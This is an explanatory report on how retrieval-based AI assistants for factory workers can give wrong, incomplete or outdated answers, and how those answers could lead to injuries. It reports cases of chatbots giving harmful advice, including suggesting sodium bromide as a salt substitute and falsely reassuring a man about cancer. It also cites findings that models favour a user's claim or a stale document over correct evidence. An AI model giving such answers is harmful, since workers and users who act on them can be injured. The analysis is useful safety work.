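# Safety risks of AI assistants on the factory floor: wrong answers, lost time and over-reliance

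## What factory assistants do and which risks workers and managers see

A factory assistant is an AI system that answers workers' questions about machines, faults and procedures. An operator types or speaks a question on a phone or a computer near the production line, and a large language model, the kind of software that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes an answer in ordinary sentences. Unlike a robot arm or software that adjusts a machine by itself, the assistant has no control over the machine. An inadequate answer, meaning one that is false, incomplete, outdated or meant for another machine or situation, therefore has no effect until somebody acts on it. This makes the danger harder to see, because someone who investigates an accident will find a worker who did the wrong thing and may never ask where the worker got the idea.

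### What workers ask, and whom

The main users of factory assistants are operators, who set up and run production lines, and maintenance technicians, who repair them. Their work is less repetitive than many people assume. Kernan Freire's (2025) dissertation at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, *LLM-Powered Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing among Factory Operators*, describes detergent lines on which one or two people fill, cap, weigh, label and pack canisters around the clock. They also change settings whenever the product changes and deal with faults when they occur.

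Some of their questions have a single answer in a manual, such as the temperature at which a certain grease needs renewing. Others are about procedures, such as how to do a trial run before production starts. The hardest questions are about faults, such as what to do when the filling machine is foaming and shows error code 33, or when the central turntable is overloaded. The right response to the overloaded turntable depends on several conditions that the manual does not state clearly.

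Kernan Freire reports that operators without an assistant rely mostly on the knowledge they have built up. They rarely open a manual and sometimes ask an experienced colleague, then shift leads or the technical department. At one of the Delft factories, a single operator runs a line during the night shift. An assistant is most useful to someone working alone like this, but no colleague is nearby to contradict it.

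The basic design of such an assistant is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds passages in stored documents and a language model writes an answer from them. *Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools* (Kernan Freire, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical version. Its knowledge base consists of manuals and work instructions supplied by managers and reports from workers on faults they have solved. Software cuts these documents into chunks of about 400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A second model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When an operator asks a question, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the software picks the chunks whose vectors are closest. The language model then receives a prompt containing those chunks, the question and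 an instruction not to respond if the chunks hold nothing relevant. The operator can open the chunks to compare them with the answer. This design avoids training a new model on the factory's documents, but the answer can be no better than the passages the search finds.

### Hazards and barriers

In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as caustic liquid in a pipe. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The liquid poses a small risk to someone walking past the closed pipe and a large one to a technician about to loosen a joint in it.

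A *barrier* is anything that can stop an error from becoming an injury, such as a colleague who calls out that a pipe is still full. An *interlock* is a barrier that lets a machine run only under safe conditions. For example, a switch cuts a packing machine's motor when someone opens the guard door. *Lockout/tagout* protects people who reach into a machine. Before clearing a jam, a technician cuts off the electricity and compressed air, padlocks the switches so nobody can turn them back on, and hangs a label on each.

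A working interlock cuts the motor regardless of what the worker believes, but lockout/tagout works only if the worker knows the job requires it and then does it. Workers may now get that knowledge from an assistant.

### How widely factories use them

The official surveys do not count factory assistants separately, so any figure for 2026 has to come from broader questions about AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8 percent of American firms used AI in some business function in the period ending 3 May 2026. The rate is lower in manufacturing. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that the rate for manufacturers rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159 percent, when the Census Bureau widened its question in late 2025 from the production of goods and services to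 any business function. That works out to roughly 12 percent of manufacturers.

The share using AI is much higher when counted by workers rather than firms, since large firms employ most people and adopt AI more often. Allen also uses a household survey in which the share of manufacturing workers using generative AI for their jobs grew by 14.5 points, or 58 percent, in the year to November 2025, which implies that about 40 percent were using it by then. But that figure includes sales and accounting staff, and American statistics class drug companies as manufacturers. Use on the factory floor is probably much lower. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that production is one of the business functions where firms are least likely to use AI. They also found that searching for information or technical help is one of the most common uses of generative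 AI, at 50 percent. This is the survey's closest category to a technician asking about a fault.

AI use looks similar in Europe. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* found that 29.9 percent of workers used AI for their job, mostly chatbots, based on telephone interviews with 70,316 people between October 2024 and January 2025. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing* describes adoption in the EU's factories as "modest and highly fragmented", with pharmaceuticals and electronics ahead of food, textiles and basic metals.

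*Half of heavy industrial workers use AI, but workplace training is lacking* (Nichols, 2026) takes its headline figure from a survey by the firm Punchcard Systems. That figure is close to Allen's 40 percent and has the same weakness, because it doesn't distinguish between workers who use a chatbot to translate an email and those who ask it how to clear a jam.

### The Delft studies

Much of what follows about how people on the factory floor see AI assistants comes from one research group. For *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (2024), Kernan Freire, He and colleagues spent two years testing assistants with operators and managers at two detergent factories in two European countries. The factories ran day and night in three shifts, on lines that could switch between more than a hundred kinds of detergent. Management wanted the project to increase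 production, shorten training and improve adherence to standard procedures. Safety was not one of the project's aims, and the researchers did not set out to measure it.

The assistant changed a good deal between the four phases.

| Phase | What people tried | Who took part | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A researcher playing the part of a voice assistant over a headset at the line | 6 operators | 18 |
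| 2 | A text chatbot connected to a simulated production line | 11 operators and managers in focus groups | 55 |
| 3 | A voice and text assistant with live machine data and a first RAG function | 5 operators, 3 managers | 60 |
| 4 | A RAG assistant answering from factory documents and workers' fault reports | 8 operators, 5 managers | 118 |

The last two phases used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that is now several generations old. Two researchers sorted the 251 comments into themes, first separately and then together. The paper reports 40 participants, but its list marks six of them as having taken part in an earlier phase, so the number of different people is probably closer to 34.

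The second paper, by Kernan Freire, Wang and colleagues, covers four managers and five operators at the second factory. The participants asked the assistant about a production problem or a standard procedure, wrote a report on a recent fault, had the system check the report's logic, and uploaded a document. They then answered open questions about benefits, risks and obstacles. These are the same nine people who represented the second factory in phase 4. The numbers of managers and operators match, and the same remarks appear word for word under different participant codes. The worried manager who appears in both papers is therefore one person, and the second appearance does not confirm the first.

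### What participants liked

The assistants were fairly well received in the two-year study, where nine participants spoke favourably of using them to solve problems. One operator liked being able to look up what the team had done the last time the same fault occurred. Others valued keeping access to an expert's knowledge when the expert was unavailable, and several expected beginners to benefit most.

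An operator at the first factory estimated that one team on one line lost about half an hour a day, and another participant said a few hours a week went on problems that somebody had already solved. The existing paperwork was little help. One operator said the standard instructions dated from 2003 or 2004 and were still in Excel.

One experienced operator objected that a colleague's solution may not work on another run, because crews adjust to the product and the condition of the line. An operator at the second factory found it faster and easier to ask a nearby expert than to use the assistant. Participants disagreed about whether the assistant would shorten training.

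These are all expectations. Kernan Freire and colleagues did not compare stoppages with and without the assistant, and most people had used it for half an hour or less when they gave their opinion.

### What worried them

Much of the unease in the two-year study was about monitoring and upkeep rather than wrong answers. Operators worried that management would use the system to watch them. One put a sticker over a camera that the researchers had installed to track where people stood along the line, and the researchers switched the tracking off in response. Others doubted that anyone would find time to keep the knowledge base up to date. The study covers safety in part of one short subsection, which also discusses the possibility that someone might deliberately enter false information.

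The safety worry rests on a single remark by a manager at the second factory, who wrote that "if the responses are not adequate, you risk safety". In the published remark, the manager doesn't mention an accident, a near miss or a particular machine. The manager was answering an online survey question about risks, with no researcher present to ask what they had in mind. A sceptic could fairly say that any careful manager would give the same answer to that question.

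Both papers build on the remark. Kernan Freire and colleagues point out that detergent factories are already dangerous, and ask who is accountable when the assistant passes on bad advice that another worker entered. Kernan Freire, Wang and colleagues are especially concerned about hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis in the documents) in a plant that processes chemicals. The researchers are reasoning sensibly about what could happen, but neither paper reports a case in which it did.

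The worry about lost time came from another manager at the second factory, who praised the assistant for speeding up small tasks but saw a drawback in "wasting time looking for a solution" when the system has no record of the problem. This worry has at least some support from others. Participants in the phase 2 focus groups feared poor recommendations from a system "only half full of knowledge", and people at the first factory said that crews documented faults badly and often left the reporting system unused. The age of the language model matters less for this worry than for the first, because a newer model may well write better answers than GPT-3.5 did but still cannot retrieve fault reports that nobody filed.

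Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong and a reasonable check would have shown it. This worry comes mainly from the researchers. Two participants said the assistant should remain a support tool, and one of them wanted operators to stay "the main actor in the work", but they were talking about who should be in charge, not predicting that workers would stop checking. Kernan Freire and colleagues make that prediction in their discussion, where they argue that an expert might spot a hallucination by intuition while a novice may lack the experience to do so. They add that long dependence on AI could weaken operators' ability to think problems through, even if the answers are accurate.

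If they are right about novices, the beginners whom participants expected to benefit most from the assistant would also be the least able to catch its mistakes. The Delft studies cannot settle whether this happens. That would require a study that gives beginners wrong answers and lasts much longer than half an hour.

Assessing safety would also require tests during real production work. Kernan Freire and colleagues defend their short sessions by noting that they tested nearly finished systems inside working factories. That is a fair defence for questions about noise, screens or wording, but a weaker one for safety. In phase 3, operators could use the assistant at the line as they saw fit, but never for long stretches of actual production. Kernan Freire, Wang and colleagues did not have operators use the assistant while running the line, because their industry partner considered that too risky.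 They say their study therefore missed factors such as time pressure. The nine people at the second factory, including the worried manager, read the assistant's answers without a stopped line in front of them or any need to act on what they read.

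## How an answer comes out wrong or incomplete

The best-known cause of an inadequate answer is the language model making something up. But an answer can also go wrong before the model starts writing, and some of these errors are harder to notice than made-up content because everything in the answer comes from a real document.

In a made-up but ordinary case, a technician on a detergent line finds a puddle under a pump and says to an AI assistant on a phone, "The dosing pump on line 2 is leaking. What do I do?" The right answer is a five-step procedure in the pump's manual. Step 1 is to lock out the pump, close the valves on both sides and release the pressure. In steps 2 to 5, the technician opens the housing, removes the old seal, fits a new one, and closes and tests the pump.

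### From speech to text

Speech recognition software first has to turn the technician's words into text. Kernan Freire and colleagues found voice input so unreliable on the factory floor, because of noise and local jargon, that they made their second assistant text-only.

The usual measure of speech recognition errors is the word error rate, roughly the share of words that the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds. *LUMO (Lightweight Unified Multilingual Orchestrator)* (2026) reports that the rate for an offline voice assistant was 4.1 percent in a quiet room at 30 decibels, 6.8 percent in office noise and 14.2 percent at 70 decibels, which is quieter than many production halls.

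A speech recogniser's average error rate also does not show which words it gets wrong. *PAREDA* (2026) tested a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on recorded research discussions. The model got 45.8 percent of technical terms wrong on average, against 7.6 percent of grammatical words. A missing "the" does the technician no harm, but if the recogniser writes "line 3" instead of "line 2", the assistant brings up the wrong pump. Whisper can also write a plausible sentence when nobody has spoken, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) found with recordings of music and room noise.

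Other evidence is more favourable to speech recognition. *EBuddy* (2026) cites work with robots in which it stayed reliable despite noise and technical vocabulary. In *VISION* (2024), Whisper learned a piece of laboratory jargon from about 40 training examples. In *RealWebAssist* (2025), added noise raised the word error rate from 1.4 to 28.1 percent, yet the success rate of an AI system on web tasks fell by only a further 1.9 percent. The language model could probably guess many of the garbled words from the rest of the sentence, but it cannot guess a line number that way. Speech recognition errors are still the easiest of these failures to fix, because the assistant can show the recognised text and let the technician correct it before the search begins.

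### Vague and leading questions

Even a perfect transcript may be too vague. Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, point out that the word "leaks" leaves open whether the trouble is in a pump's seals, its pipe fittings or somewhere else. They tested a RAG assistant on troubleshooting manuals from the shipbuilder Fincantieri. For each of 25 procedures they wrote four questions, varying whether the question used the manual's terms or looser synonyms and whether it named the right manual. The search passed four passages to the language model, and these included the right one 41 percent of the time when the question used the manual's terms and 19 percent when it used synonyms.

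The researchers then read the answers from Qwen, the best of the three language models they tried, and compared them with the correct procedures.

| How the worker asks | All steps | Some steps | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual's terms, manual named | 64% | 28% | 8% |
| Synonyms, manual named | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| Manual's terms, manual not named | 44% | 20% | 36% |
| Synonyms, manual not named | 24% | 20% | 56% |

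Each row is based on only 25 questions, and the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card. A current frontier model would probably do better, but it would still depend on a search that usually missed the right passage. Seven of the 16 complete answers in the top row also contained extra steps.

The bottom row is the most worrying because someone who can neither use the manual's terms nor name the manual is probably a newcomer, and the Delft participants expected newcomers to benefit most. Rossi and colleagues sensibly recommend teaching operators the terms, but this means the assistant works best for people who have already had some training.

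A question can also lead to a wrong answer if it assumes the cause of the fault. If the technician asks, "Which bolts do I tighten to stop the pump leaking?", the search will favour passages about bolts, and the language model may treat the bolts as the cause. Kernan Freire and colleagues advise factories to warn operators about leading questions but did not measure the effect. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) cites Li and colleagues (2025), who found that language models can favour a user's claim over conflicting evidence from a database.

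### The right procedure for the wrong machine

A factory may own several dosing pumps with nearly identical manuals. Similarity search is bad at telling them apart because it ranks passages by meaning, and their meanings are nearly the same. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days", where both versions match a question about the policy almost equally well. Two pumps that differ only in type number and maximum pressure would pose the same problem.

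Even the right manual sometimes gives more than one procedure for the same symptom. In the Fincantieri manuals, missing vibration readings can come from a loose cable or a broken sensor, and each has its own procedure.

Searching for exact words is only a partial solution, because manufacturers use different names for the same part, as *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (2026) notes about aircraft. It would be better to identify the machine before the search starts, for instance by having the technician scan a code on the pump. Rossi and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest it would help. When the question used the manual's terms, also naming the manual cut the share of wrong answers from 36 percent to 8 percent.

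### How five steps become four

At roughly 300 words each, the Delft assistant's 400-token passages are short enough to split a procedure. Suppose that in the pump's manual a section on greasing comes just before the seal procedure, and that the cuts fall like this:

- Passage A has 310 tokens on greasing, then the 90 tokens of step 1.
- Passage B has the 360 tokens of steps 2 to 5, then 40 tokens on storing spare parts.

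Passage B is almost entirely about changing a seal, so it closely matches a question about a leaking pump. Passage A's vector mostly reflects its text about grease, so a fault report on another leaking pump and a parts list for seals may both match the question better than passage A does. In that case, if the system sends only the three best matches, the language model receives steps 2 to 5 without step 1, and it may well renumber them 1 to 4.

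The technician then reads four correct steps, the first of which is to open the housing of a pump under pressure. Checking the answer against its source would not help much, because passage B is also missing step 1. The only clue is that the passage's numbered list starts at 2. Some systems let neighbouring passages overlap, and an overlap of at least 90 tokens would keep step 1 in passage B.

*Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools* does not report a case like this, but its scoring scheme allows for one. An answer with four of the five correct steps gets half a point for completeness, whichever step is missing.

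*Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (Ha and Islam, 2026) reports a case of incomplete retrieval. Its assistant for aircraft engine technicians retrieves five whole pages at a time and treats each page as complete in itself. One of the eight test questions asked how to remove a cylinder, a procedure that continues onto a second page, and the assistant did not retrieve all of it. Another part of the software still listed the hand tools for the job, which could make a partial answer look complete.

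One remedy is to cut documents in better places. Taiwo and Yusoff (2026), in *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents*, compared four ways of cutting 60 documents from the gas company Nigeria LNG. They scored each by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the top result is always useful and 0.5 if the first useful result always comes second. Cutting at headings scored 0.644, against 0.575 for cutting at a fixed length. Cutting at headings did worse at finding all the useful passages, though this partly reflects its larger passages. Every method did badly on piping diagrams, where a technician might look up which valves isolate a pump.

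*Vision-Guided Chunking Is All You Need* (2025) adds a rule never to split numbered steps. *An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs* (2025) recommends splitting a document by section where possible, and otherwise using passages of 512 to 1,024 tokens for technical answers, more than Delft's 400.

*Prescriptive Agents based on RAG for Automated Maintenance (PARAM)* (2025) reports that its prompts typically filled only 3 to 4 percent of the text its Llama models could take in. An assistant would therefore have room to fetch a whole procedure whenever any part of it matches the question. Even then, it would miss a lockout instruction that appears only in a safety chapter at the front of the manual.

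### Outdated and conflicting documents

The search may find the whole procedure, but in an old version that tells the technician to drain the pump through a valve the factory has since removed. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, studied how language models handle outdated documents. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance in medicine, law, software or platform policy had reversed. They took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and added one outdated document.

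In a medical subset of about 50 questions per model, the document turned 30 percent of Llama's correct answers and 37 percent of Qwen's into wrong ones. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

Designers commonly tell an assistant to answer from the supplied passages so that it doesn't make things up, and the Delft prompt is a mild version of this instruction. But the instruction probably also makes the assistant more likely to repeat an outdated passage.

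A factory also differs from the experiment because a language model may have learned current medical advice in training, but it was not trained on the plant's own documents. If the search returns only the old version of a document, the model has no correct answer to use instead, so the technician will almost certainly get the old version.

The outcome is less obvious when the search returns both current and obsolete information. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this by placing an obsolete statement beside the current one. Accuracy fell, and whenever an answer changed for the worse, the model had chosen the obsolete value. However, the obsolete values in this test often matched general knowledge while the new ones contradicted it, which would have favoured the obsolete values. General knowledge would not favour an obsolete valve number in this way.

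Putting a date on a document helps less than stating when its guidance stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document with two different dates for the question, one before the guidance changed and one after, and the answers hardly differed. When the text stated when the guidance stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and the largest Llama model in at least 47. This suggests that a factory assistant is more likely to recognize an outdated instruction if it is marked "withdrawn in March 2025, replaced by instruction 12" than if it is marked only "issued 2004".

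Ranking newer documents higher also reduced errors, by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, but only when the dates were accurate. Dates can be misleading because, for example, resaving an old spreadsheet gives it a new date.

The Delft assistant partly guards against another kind of conflict, between a manual and a colleague's trick. It queries manuals and workers' fault reports separately and shows the two answers apart, so a technician can at least see when they contradict each other. None of these measures helps if the only version is an old one, as at the Delft factory whose work instructions dated from 2003 or 2004.

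### What the documents do not contain

If the knowledge base has no procedure for the leaking pump, the language model may write one anyway. Rossi and colleagues removed entries from their knowledge base and asked the same questions again. When the questions were precise and named the manual, 60 percent of the answers were now wrong, but 28 percent still contained every correct step because the model had adapted procedures for similar components. The researchers consider this ability useful when a fault is undocumented and time is short.

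They also warn that such answers need careful checking, and this warning seems more important than the promise, because a good guess and a bad one look alike to the reader. Most of the bad ones reused the wrong procedure, merged several procedures into one, or gave generic advice. The Delft assistant's instruction not to respond without relevant passages may not prevent these errors, since a passage about a slightly different pump can easily seem relevant.

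The right action may depend on the current state of the machine, such as the pressure in a pipe or which detergent is running, and no document contains that information. Kernan Freire and colleagues connected their third assistant to live machine data, but the factory's wireless network was unstable and operators sometimes waited 30 seconds for a response. The researchers suggest that an assistant without live data should ask the operator for critical readings, such as a pressure level. This is a good idea as long as the operator reads the right gauge.

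### Adding a diagnostic tool

Some factories already have software that diagnoses faults from sensor readings. It seems natural to give its diagnosis to the assistant and let the language model combine it with the other information it has. Kim tested how well this works in 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, with 25 runs of normal operation and 25 of each of five faults.

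Seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, received a numerical summary of each run and named the fault. They did this twice, so that Kim could see how often an answer changed by chance, and a third time with the output of a diagnostic tool added. The tool was a conventional statistical model Kim had trained on other runs.

The tool's verdict raised the language models' accuracy from 64.67 percent to 77.43 percent, but the tool alone was right 83.33 percent of the time. On average, a worker would have done better to read the tool's verdict and ignore the language models. Picking the right source each time would have given 92.76 percent, so the language models were sometimes right when the tool was wrong.

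Kim separates two ways of losing that advantage. In a *missed correction*, the tool is right and the language model's own answer is wrong, and the combined answer stays wrong. This happened in 140 of 295 cases. In a *harmful acceptance*, the language model changes a right answer to a wrong one after receiving the tool's mistaken verdict. This happened in 15 of 99 cases, and in 14 of them the model repeated a false alarm about a plant that was running normally. Missed corrections were therefore the larger problem, and one could send a technician to the wrong part of a machine even though the factory's own software had found the fault.

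Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave up its own answer when the tool disagreed, while Claude Opus 5.5 kept its own. When only the tool was right, Sonnet 5 accepted its verdict in 56 of 58 cases, but when the tool was wrong, Sonnet 5 kept only 3 of its 12 correct answers. Opus 5.5 kept all 15 of its correct answers when the tool was wrong, but accepted none of the tool's 15 corrections.

Changing the prompt reduced harmful acceptances but increased missed corrections. When Kim told the models to weigh both sources and not defer automatically to either, harmful acceptances fell to 6 and missed corrections rose to 161. When Kim also reminded each model of its earlier diagnosis, harmful acceptances fell to zero and missed corrections rose to 215.

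There is reason to be cautious about the exact figures, because the plant was simulated and Kim chose a tool that made enough mistakes to leave room for disagreement. The prompt also described the tool's diagnosis as "not itself physical evidence", which may have led the models to give it less weight. In 22 comparisons on data from real bearings, the combination did clearly better than the better source once and clearly worse three times. The other 18 were inconclusive. Still, a factory with a proven diagnostic tool has good reason to show workers its diagnosis directly, at least until tests show that the assistant's combined answer is better.

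### Keeping the knowledge base in order

A better knowledge base would prevent many of these failures, but someone has to build it. A new assistant may have manuals but few fault reports, so workers find it of little use and have little reason to write the reports it lacks. Kernan Freire and colleagues call this the cold start problem. The Delft factories had already had a similar problem. One employee recalled that the company had bought tablets for documentation seven years earlier and that the staff never adopted them.

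Workers may record information that is unsafe or untrue. One operator said somebody had restarted a stopped line by pouring water over a canister in the filling machine. In a fault report, this would count as a solution that worked, but the next reader would not learn whether the machine was off at the time or whether the trick is safe with another product. Another operator said that people often turned over the cards for routine maintenance without doing the task.

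With the last Delft assistant, an operator's report went through two checks before it entered the knowledge base. First, a language model looked for gaps in the report's reasoning and contradictions with earlier reports, and the operator could revise the report or submit it unchanged. The report then waited in a queue until an expert approved it. The managers insisted on the expert's approval.

The Delft researchers did not measure how many bad reports either check would catch. The expert's review seems more important for safety than the check for contradictions. If several crews use the same dangerous workaround, their reports will agree, and a check for contradictions won't reveal the problem. But it was hard for the expert to ask a report's writer what really happened, because the researchers had promised the operators anonymity and the reports did not show who wrote them.

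Automatic checks can also cover manuals. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) uses a fine-tuned language model to look for discrepancies between the language versions of farm machinery manuals, of which a single machine can have up to 20. Such a check would be useful in a factory whose workers read different languages.

Software can also help remove old entries. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a system that stores facts in a fixed form, such as a grease, a property and a value, and retires the old value when a newer entry contradicts it. On questions about changing software code and settings, its accuracy was 0.95 to 1.00, compared with 0.20 to 0.47 for ordinary RAG. The rule suits a temperature limit better than a rewritten procedure, where the change may be a new step or a different order. It also always favors the newest entry, so a mistaken new entry would retire a correct old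 one, which makes it more important to approve entries before they are added.

All this takes time that factories may not have. An operator who had seen earlier systems fail said of the updating, "It takes so many man-hours, and you just don't have those." Kernan Freire and colleagues did not count the hours. As a rough comparison, one operator thought each team lost half an hour a day on problems that had already been solved, which comes to an hour and a half per line over three shifts. If upkeep took longer than that for each line, it would use more working time than the assistant could save, although an hour of an expert's time is probably cheaper than an hour of stopped production.

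Factories will therefore have to choose what to keep current. Kernan Freire and colleagues suggest using the questions workers ask most often as a guide. That makes sense for saving time, but it would leave rare and dangerous jobs until last. Rossi and colleagues point out that even experienced operators have little practice with rare failures and have to rely on the written procedure.

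## How a wrong answer leads to an injury

An inadequate answer can injure someone only if several things happen. The worker has to believe it, which is easy after a run of correct answers, and act on it. The action has to bring someone into contact with a hazard, such as a moving part, compressed air or a caustic liquid. The remaining safeguards have to fail, and the contact has to be bad enough to cause harm. The person hurt may not be the one who asked. For example, a technician who restarts a line on bad advice may injure a colleague at the other end.

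Once someone acts on a mistake, what happens next does not depend on where the mistake came from. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (Hale, 2026) summarises an official investigation of an explosion at a Shell plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, in June 2025. Some valves were opened by mistake, and flammable gas flowed back into a furnace and exploded. Fifteen employees had to evacuate, and Shell estimated the damage at $95 million. The same could happen if a worker opened the wrong valve because an assistant had named it.

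### Kinds of dangerous answer

The simplest kind of wrong answer is a *wrong instruction*, such as telling a technician to open a valve that should stay shut. IBTimes UK's *US man poisons himself after following ChatGPT's dietary advice* traces a case outside industry from the wrong answer to the injury. A 60-year-old man asked ChatGPT for a substitute for table salt, and it suggested sodium bromide, a chemical with industrial uses. He ate it for three months and was hospitalized with hallucinations and paranoia. The poison worked slowly enough that someone could have noticed in time, but injuries from machines rarely happen that slowly.

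An answer with a *missing precaution* contains only correct steps but leaves out one that protects the worker, like the pump procedure that lost its lockout step. The safety office at Michigan Tech, an American university, argued in August 2026 that the most dangerous AI-written safety drafts are those that are "80% correct" but lack the critical controls, rather than wild inventions. The figure is not a measurement, but the argument is sound, because someone who knows the machine may notice a wrong instruction on the screen more easily than a missing one. OECD's *AI Hiking Recommendation Leads to Rescue of Unprepared Hiker in Zhejiang* (2026), an AI-written summary of press reports, describes a similar omission. A chatbot recommended a mountain route without warning about its difficulty or the equipment it required, and the hiker was injured and trapped.

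In *false reassurance*, the assistant wrongly tells a worker that there is no danger. A technician might ask whether a pump is safe to open and read that it loses its pressure as soon as it stops. Another machine-written summary, OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), describes an Irishman with a sore throat who delayed seeing a doctor because ChatGPT had told him cancer was unlikely. He turned out to have late-stage oesophageal cancer. False reassurance can leave people worse off than having no assistant, because someone who asks whether a thing is safe already has doubts and might otherwise have checked.

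An assistant can also diagnose a fault correctly but recommend a dangerous fix. Suppose it works out that a dirty sensor on the guard door has stopped the machine, and recommends bypassing the sensor. The worker sees the dirt and so has good reason to trust the rest of the answer. This answer would get full marks on a test that scored only the diagnosis.

Even a correct answer can come too late to prevent an injury. A technician who grows impatient during a wait like those in the Delft study may loosen a joint in a pipe that is still full.

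### A jammed filling machine

In a made-up example, an operator in the third week of the job is alone on a detergent line at three in the morning. A canister has wedged itself under the filling head. A cylinder driven by compressed air, which normally pushes each canister into place, has stopped halfway and is pressing against the jam. The operator asks the assistant how to clear a jammed filling machine and gets four steps:

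1. Press the stop button.
2. Open the guard door.
3. Pull out the jammed canister.
4. Close the door and restart the machine.

The assistant has left out the manual's step on isolating the energy supply, perhaps because the search retrieved only part of the procedure.

The operator follows the steps. Opening the door trips the interlock, which cuts the motor, so the machine looks switched off. But the interlock doesn't release the compressed air, and only the jammed canister is holding the cylinder back. When the operator pulls the canister free, the cylinder finishes its stroke and crushes the operator's hand against the frame.

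An accident is plausible in this setting. *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout–LOTO)*, a fact sheet from the Teamsters, an American trade union, cites government data in which operators of packaging equipment, printing presses and conveyors have the most accidents.

### The answer against the lockout/tagout rule

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, issued the American rule on lockout/tagout, 29 CFR 1910.147, in 1989. As amended in 2011, *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* counts unjamming a machine as servicing if the worker could be exposed to an unexpected start or a release of energy. The rule does not cover normal production, but it does cover clearing a jam that interrupts production if the worker has to remove or bypass a guard or reach into a danger zone.

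Minor servicing that is routine, repetitive and integral to production is exempt only if the employer provides other effective protection. A factory where canisters jam every hour might try to rely on this exception, but nothing in this example protects the operator from the cylinder.

For work that the rule does cover, it sets out six steps in a fixed order:

1. Know what kind of energy the machine holds, how much, and how to control it.
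2. Shut the machine down in an orderly way.
3. Isolate it from every energy source.
4. Put a lock or tag on each isolating device.
5. Release or restrain any stored energy.
6. Verify that the isolation has worked before starting.

The assistant's answer contains only the second step. Pressing the stop button doesn't count as isolation, because the rule explicitly excludes push buttons and other control-circuit devices. The answer also leaves out what the rule requires before a restart, such as checking that everyone is clear of the machine.

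Compressed air already in the cylinder injured the operator's hand, and step 5 deals with that air. An answer that only added switching off the electricity at the main switch and padlocking it would look like a proper lockout procedure but still allow the same accident.

The complete procedure might have been the wrong answer too. Under the rule, only authorized employees may lock out a machine, and the employer must first train them to recognize and control its energy sources. If the operator lacked that training, the right answer was to leave the guard door shut and call a technician. An assistant cannot reliably give that answer unless it knows who is asking.

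The rule also requires a written procedure for a machine like this one. Employers may do without one only for simple machines that meet eight conditions, including a single energy source and no dangerous stored energy. The factory should have a document for the assistant to retrieve, but some factories don't. According to ReliaMag's *Lockout/Tagout Reference*, a trade guide, OSHA cites employers for violating the documented-procedure requirement more often than any other part of the rule. The citations don't show how many factories lack procedures, but they are a reason to check that the documents exist before connecting an assistant to the files. The yearly inspection that the rule requires might not catch a wrong answer from the assistant, because the inspector can find the written procedure correct while the assistant gives operators four steps of its own.

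### What could still stop the accident

Several barriers stand between the four-step answer and the crushed hand. The operator's inexperience weakens more than half of them.

| Barrier | How it could stop the accident | Effect of inexperience |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's own knowledge | The operator realizes that the cylinder may still be under pressure | Weaker: a novice may never have seen one move after a stop |
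| Warning label on the guard door | It reminds the operator to cut off the air | Weaker: a novice may not know which valve to close |
| Lockout/tagout | It releases the air and keeps the supply shut | Weaker: a novice may not notice that the answer omits it |
| Ban on untrained staff clearing jams | The operator calls a technician | Weaker: a novice may not know that the ban covers this job |
| Interlock on the guard door | It stops the motor, but not the cylinder | None |
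| Valve that vents the cylinder when the door opens | It removes the pressure | None, but this machine has no such valve |
| Colleague nearby | The colleague shouts before the hand goes in | None, but nobody else is there at night |

An experienced operator who received the same answer would have four more good chances to avoid the injury. The novice may lose all four because of inexperience, which is also why they asked the assistant. A risk assessment that treats these barriers as independent will therefore underestimate the likelihood of the accident.

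The venting valve would have protected the novice despite the bad answer, which makes it a better investment than another warning on the screen. But automatic protection doesn't cover every case. A door interlock, for example, protects people only if nobody is inside when the door is closed. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* summarises a 2019 OSHA case in which a worker entered a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door. A robotic arm then struck the worker.

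How much of the blame belongs to the assistant depends on what the novice would have done without it. The novice might have called a technician, in which case the answer made things worse. But the novice might also have opened the door and pulled at the canister anyway, in which case an answer that mentioned the compressed air could have prevented an injury. Nobody appears to have measured which is more common.

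### Known cases of harm

There appears to be no well-documented public case of a factory worker being injured after following an AI assistant's answer. The closest cases are in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI. One is the death of a 24-year-old worker at a car parts factory in Manesar, India, in 2015, but a robot killed him and no advice was involved. The other, *Report 6855*, is a 2025 news story about "illegal advice" from the chatbot of the hardware retailer Bunnings.

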